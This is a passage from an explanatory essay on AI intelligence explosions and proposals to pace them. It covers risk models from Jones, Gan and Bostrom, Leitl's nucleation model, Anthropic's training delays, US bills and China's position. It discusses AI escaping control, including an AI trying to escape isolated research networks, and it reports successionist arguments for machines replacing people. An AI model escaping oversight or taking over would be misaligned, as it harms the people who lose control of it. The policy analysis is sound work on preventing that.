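| Half the last | 7% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 3% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, money can't raise wellbeing above a maximum, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth therefore justifies taking only a small risk. Halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, justifies a much larger one because extra life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore comes from medicine. Jones doesn't claim to know the right figures, and he made up the yearly risks in the first model.

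If Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk in the middle row falls from 7 to 3 per cent when the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent when AI halves it. It rises because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so without AI all future generations go on dying at the old rate. Bostrom reached a different conclusion in 2003, that people who care about the future should put safety first, because he compared reaching an advanced civilisation sooner with reaching it later. Jones says that it may be best to wait while waiting can still reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it can't. A society that would accept a 30 per cent risk as its only chance of longer life would be foolish to take that risk if two years of work could bring it down to 10 per cent.

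### What a year of safety research buys

Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown in any proposal to slow AI down. His main scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would reduce this chance to 40 per cent. For that to happen, each month of research would have to reduce all later danger by about 8 per cent.

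If research were half as productive, the same equations give a risk of about 57 per cent after the pause. At a tenth of the assumed productivity the risk is about 72 per cent. At a hundredth it is slightly above 75 per cent, because the existing AI remains a danger during the pause. When the risk is 75 per cent, living people who value all their years equally gain from a year's wait if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.13 of a percentage point. So in this scenario even they benefit from a pause, unless safety research is almost useless. The case is weaker if the starting risk is small, since there is less danger to remove and more people would have lived to enjoy success without the pause.

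Delay causes losses besides deaths. Gan also considers a year in which a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, after which development resumes at its original pace and safety research keeps the spare capacity. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and they receive nothing for the first two and a half years. That is a serious loss for anyone who relies on the service, but small compared with the benefit of a large cut in the risk of disaster.

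Bostrom expects a year of safety research to be worth most once the system is finished, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then pausing before releasing it. In one example, where the system is five years away and the risk is 20 per cent, people who could choose freely would build it without delay and then wait about 16 months. This result depends on his assumption that safety research speeds up greatly once the system exists. It also requires a period between having the system and losing control of it, which a hard-edged Singularity might not allow.

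He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including that it might become permanent. On the person-affecting view, that would be the worst kind of delay, because everyone now alive would die without the treatment.

### Would slower progress save the same people?

People need the medicine, but they may not need an intelligence explosion to get it. If slower progress in AI and biology would give half of the people now alive the same 1,400 years, people could expect about 700 years on average without an immediate launch. The largest risk worth taking to launch immediately would then fall from 97 to about 50 per cent. If slower progress would give nine in ten people those years, the largest risk worth taking would fall to about 10 per cent.

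Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. A commenter complained that he had considered many possible speeds of safety research in detail but had not estimated how likely such a medical breakthrough was. Elsewhere in the discussion, Bostrom wrote that technical progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

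He doubts that such AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach billions of people. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would probably need trials too, and in his model their benefits arrive on the day of the launch. If discovering the treatments took one year with an explosion and ten with slower progress, and testing and manufacture took another ten years either way, the explosion would bring the treatments nine years earlier. At today's death rate, about 7 per cent of living people would die in those nine years. For the living, an explosion would therefore be worth at most about 7 percentage points more risk than the slower course. That is still more than half a billion people, but far below 97 per cent.

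### If machines replaced people

All these calculations treat human extinction as a loss, but some people disagree. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who also wrote the simple growth equations, described intelligent machines as humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to take over while people faded away, and thought little of value had to be lost. More recently, the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Häggström calls people who favour replacement "AI successionists", and notes that Bostrom isn't one of them. Four speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, express a milder hope that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth, which doesn't require anyone to die.

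Anyone who counts all worthwhile lives equally has to take some of the successionist view seriously. The 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay in Bostrom's 2003 paper are all minds running on computers, and the disaster he wanted to prevent was the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, human or not.

But machines that replaced people might not have worthwhile lives, or any experiences at all. Yudkowsky came to believe that his first design would have filled space with computers that had no programs to run, with nobody there to value the result. A slightly better chance of good successors is therefore worth a very long delay, whether someone hopes for machine successors or human descendants. The successionist view also ignores the eight billion people alive now, who can be glad to have successors outlive them without agreeing to be killed by them.

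## Can the start and early speed of an explosion be influenced?

Waiting for a safer explosion is an option only if people can affect when one starts. Leitl thought they could affect both its start and its early speed. On 9 June 2002 he described the development of AI as "nucleated exponential processes" in a world that otherwise changed slowly. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a speck of dust starts a crystal, which then spreads. Leitl saw each project that could start a runaway as a nucleus, like that speck. He told Yudkowsky that people could influence the number of nuclei and the strength of the positive feedback that makes each one grow.

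### Fewer starts or slower growth

If ten projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance per year of starting an explosion, the average wait for the first explosion is about two years. With two such projects, the average wait is about ten years, though there is still about a 10 per cent chance of an explosion in the first year. A project that gives up on its own makes little difference, since going from ten projects to nine lengthens the average wait by less than three months.

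The strength of the feedback determines how long people have to respond once an explosion has started. Suppose people can no longer stop it once AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, which is about ten doublings. If each doubling takes a month, they have ten months. If growth is half as fast, they have twenty. Slower growth also makes emergency measures more useful. If governments need three months to agree to stop the explosion, AI becomes eight times as capable in that time at one doubling a month, but less than three times as capable at half that rate.

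The growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p has two parameters, though Leitl wrote of a single feedback parameter. Halving k, which sets the general pace, doubles the time AI needs to reach any given level. Reducing p to 1 or below prevents a singularity. Governments can lower k, for instance by limiting computing power, but no law can change how quickly ideas get harder to find, which largely determines p.

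A one-off delay postpones the explosion without changing the number of nuclei or the feedback. This may give safety researchers more time, but once growth starts, people have the same amount of time to respond as they would have had without the delay.

Leitl's model also treats the nuclei as separate, but AI companies hire one another's staff, copy one another's methods and buy the same chips. If Hanson is right that the necessary insights come from the whole economy, there may be no small set of projects to count.

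Yudkowsky thought the model was wrong, but he mainly complained that Leitl hadn't matched its variables to anything in the real world. "What leverage? Explain," he wrote to Leitl, and asked whether the cause would be an act of Congress or a magic wand. Leitl had offered very little beyond his hopes for uploading and a research ban, and he hadn't said how to enforce the ban. In an online chat, he had suggested that the first uploads wait to make themselves smarter until they had scanned a few million people and spread them across the solar system.

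The measures Leitl listed on 13 June, such as tracking hardware purchases, were more practical. But he never estimated how much any of them would slow AI down, so Yudkowsky's complaint was justified.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies made a similar complaint about the whole world in an open letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

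### What could slow the feedback?

By 2026 people had proposed several ways to weaken the feedback. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Ord lists a similar monthly limit, enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods of recursive self-improvement.

A limit on growth is the closest thing to a legal limit on Leitl's feedback parameter. But a regulator who limits growth to 10 per cent a month has to choose what to measure, and the same progress can look modest on one scale and explosive on another, as with chess ratings.

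Computing power is easier to count, which gives the AI Futures Project a practical reason to favour caps on how much of it companies use for AI research. Under Jones's equation with λ at 0.5, a company would have to give up three quarters of its research computing to halve its pace of research. A cap that removed a quarter would slow research by about 13 per cent.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard reports on their use of AI in research. The reports could cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Reporting wouldn't slow an explosion by itself. But companies use their newest systems internally first, so without reports, outsiders might not notice that an explosion had started. The figures would also help researchers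 estimate r, and so judge whether the feedback can run away.

If an explosion started, governments might need to interrupt it quickly. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with data-centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular research jobs. They also suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, so that an AI trying to escape couldn't easily reach the outside world. Governments would have to prepare these measures in advance, because an explosion could outpace normal lawmaking.

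### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal would affect both the number of nuclei and the feedback. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the central claim of *AI 2040* is that a treaty on computing power is needed instead of voluntary promises by companies.

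A treaty like this could reduce the number of nuclei, because a project without enough chips can't start a runaway. It could also weaken the feedback by limiting how many AI researchers the remaining projects could run and how many experiments those researchers could do. Such a treaty is a much better answer to Yudkowsky than Leitl's, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But the ten-year delay is part of a scenario, so it isn't evidence that a real treaty would cause one that long.

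Plan A also needs two rival governments to agree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. They spent most of a week on several tentative proposals and said none was as well developed as Plan A.

Some politicians want to prevent an explosion from starting at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill resembles Leitl's ban on critical research, though Leitl wanted to lift his ban once people were less vulnerable. An American ban wouldn't bind projects in other countries.

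### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

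The six-week delay may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can begin the delayed training run with better methods than it would have had in November.

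Anthropic also introduced a rule that does weaken the feedback. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require every leading company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and let a regulator lengthen the period.

The table shows how such a wait would affect generation time in the simplest case, where only the newest model can do useful research and all research stops during the wait.

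| Days needed to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 104 | 180 |
| 30 | 30 | 44 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 95 |

A wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when research is fastest, which is when people would most need one. If AI could build its successor in five days, a 14-day wait would make each generation take almost four times as long. A 90-day wait would rule out a singularity because each generation would take at least that long, but capability could still grow sixteenfold every year if each generation were twice as capable as the last. Companies could also respond by making larger improvements in each generation.

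In practice, people and older models can keep working during the wait, so its effect would be smaller than in the table. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

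It is hard to know how much a few extra months would improve safety. On the assumptions of Gan's main scenario, four extra months of safety research would reduce the chance of losing control from 75 to about 63 per cent, while three extra days would reduce it only to 74.7 per cent. So the 90-day wait might matter a good deal, but the delay to pretraining might hardly matter unless Anthropic uses the six weeks to make an unusually important safety improvement.

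Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, partly because some job candidates prefer a responsible employer. Such copying might let one company influence several nuclei, which is probably the best argument for a unilateral rule. But thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

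### What Washington and Beijing have done

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September Trump signed an accord with the heads of several leading AI companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since told leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

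In early December three members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which goes much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The bill would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to AI development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let the government weaken the feedback in every American project at once.

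Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin until 18 months after the draft became law. If that happened in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully autonomous AI researcher.

Two rival bills do less to limit the pace. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. But a company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so requiring approval for release doesn't by itself slow the feedback. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Like SAFE, both bills would let the government block dangerous models.

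None of the three had become law by 4 December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. But the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor. Lau and colleagues think the states may act sooner, since the Democrats also gained six governorships.

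American and Chinese diplomacy has so far produced a way to share warnings. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding during an explosion, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

### Could anyone check?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept its promises. It had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough.

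The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Much of that research could also make models more capable, and Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. For example, a better method of finding errors in an AI's reasoning might help equally with correcting dangerous behaviour and training a stronger successor.

Amodei's proposed law would partly solve this problem by placing independent evaluators inside companies and giving them roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators. They could see when a training run began and which models the researchers were using, though they would still have to judge what counted as capabilities research.

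Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more generally that nobody has explained what pacing the frontier would mean or how anyone would enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway, and worries that they will choose a flawed version if better ones aren't ready. His complaint was reasonable in November 2026, but the SAFE draft and the proposed waiting period have since made pacing more definite.

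### Would the research move to China?

Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that a slowdown would hold back liberal democracies before it held back rogue states. This objection is strongest if countries' AI projects progress independently, and today they don't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy proven methods, and can benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from and slow down too.

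ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Companies could lose less ground than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. For the same reason, limiting computing power would also do less to slow an explosion. Delaying the public release of new models would probably preserve the American lead best, since Chinese companies would have to wait for them too, but it would do little to slow an explosion inside an American company.

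The United States could therefore probably slow down for a few months without China's agreement and keep its lead, but not for several years. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

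### Who controls the brakes?

A government with the power to stop dangerous projects could also use it to stop a political opponent's project. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of models that put the public at unacceptable risk, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well. He would still give the government this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work.

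Fixed rules leave less room for favouritism. An official enforcing a 90-day wait mostly has to check dates, although someone must still decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. Reducing the number of projects carries a greater risk of favouritism. If a government licensed two of ten companies and closed the rest, the average wait in Leitl's model would rise from about two years to ten, but those two companies, and whoever controlled them, would have the technology to themselves.

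All these measures could also delay the benefits of AI, some more than others. A company that can't use a new model for capabilities research can still sell it to customers or use it to study a disease, whereas a limit on training delays every use. If a 90-day wait postponed superhuman AI by four months, about 20 million people would die during those four months, some of whom might otherwise have lived.

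The gain in safety could easily outweigh that loss. If the risk is 20 per cent and only living people count, a four-month delay has to cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even if safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, four months of it would cut the risk by almost 0.6 percentage points.
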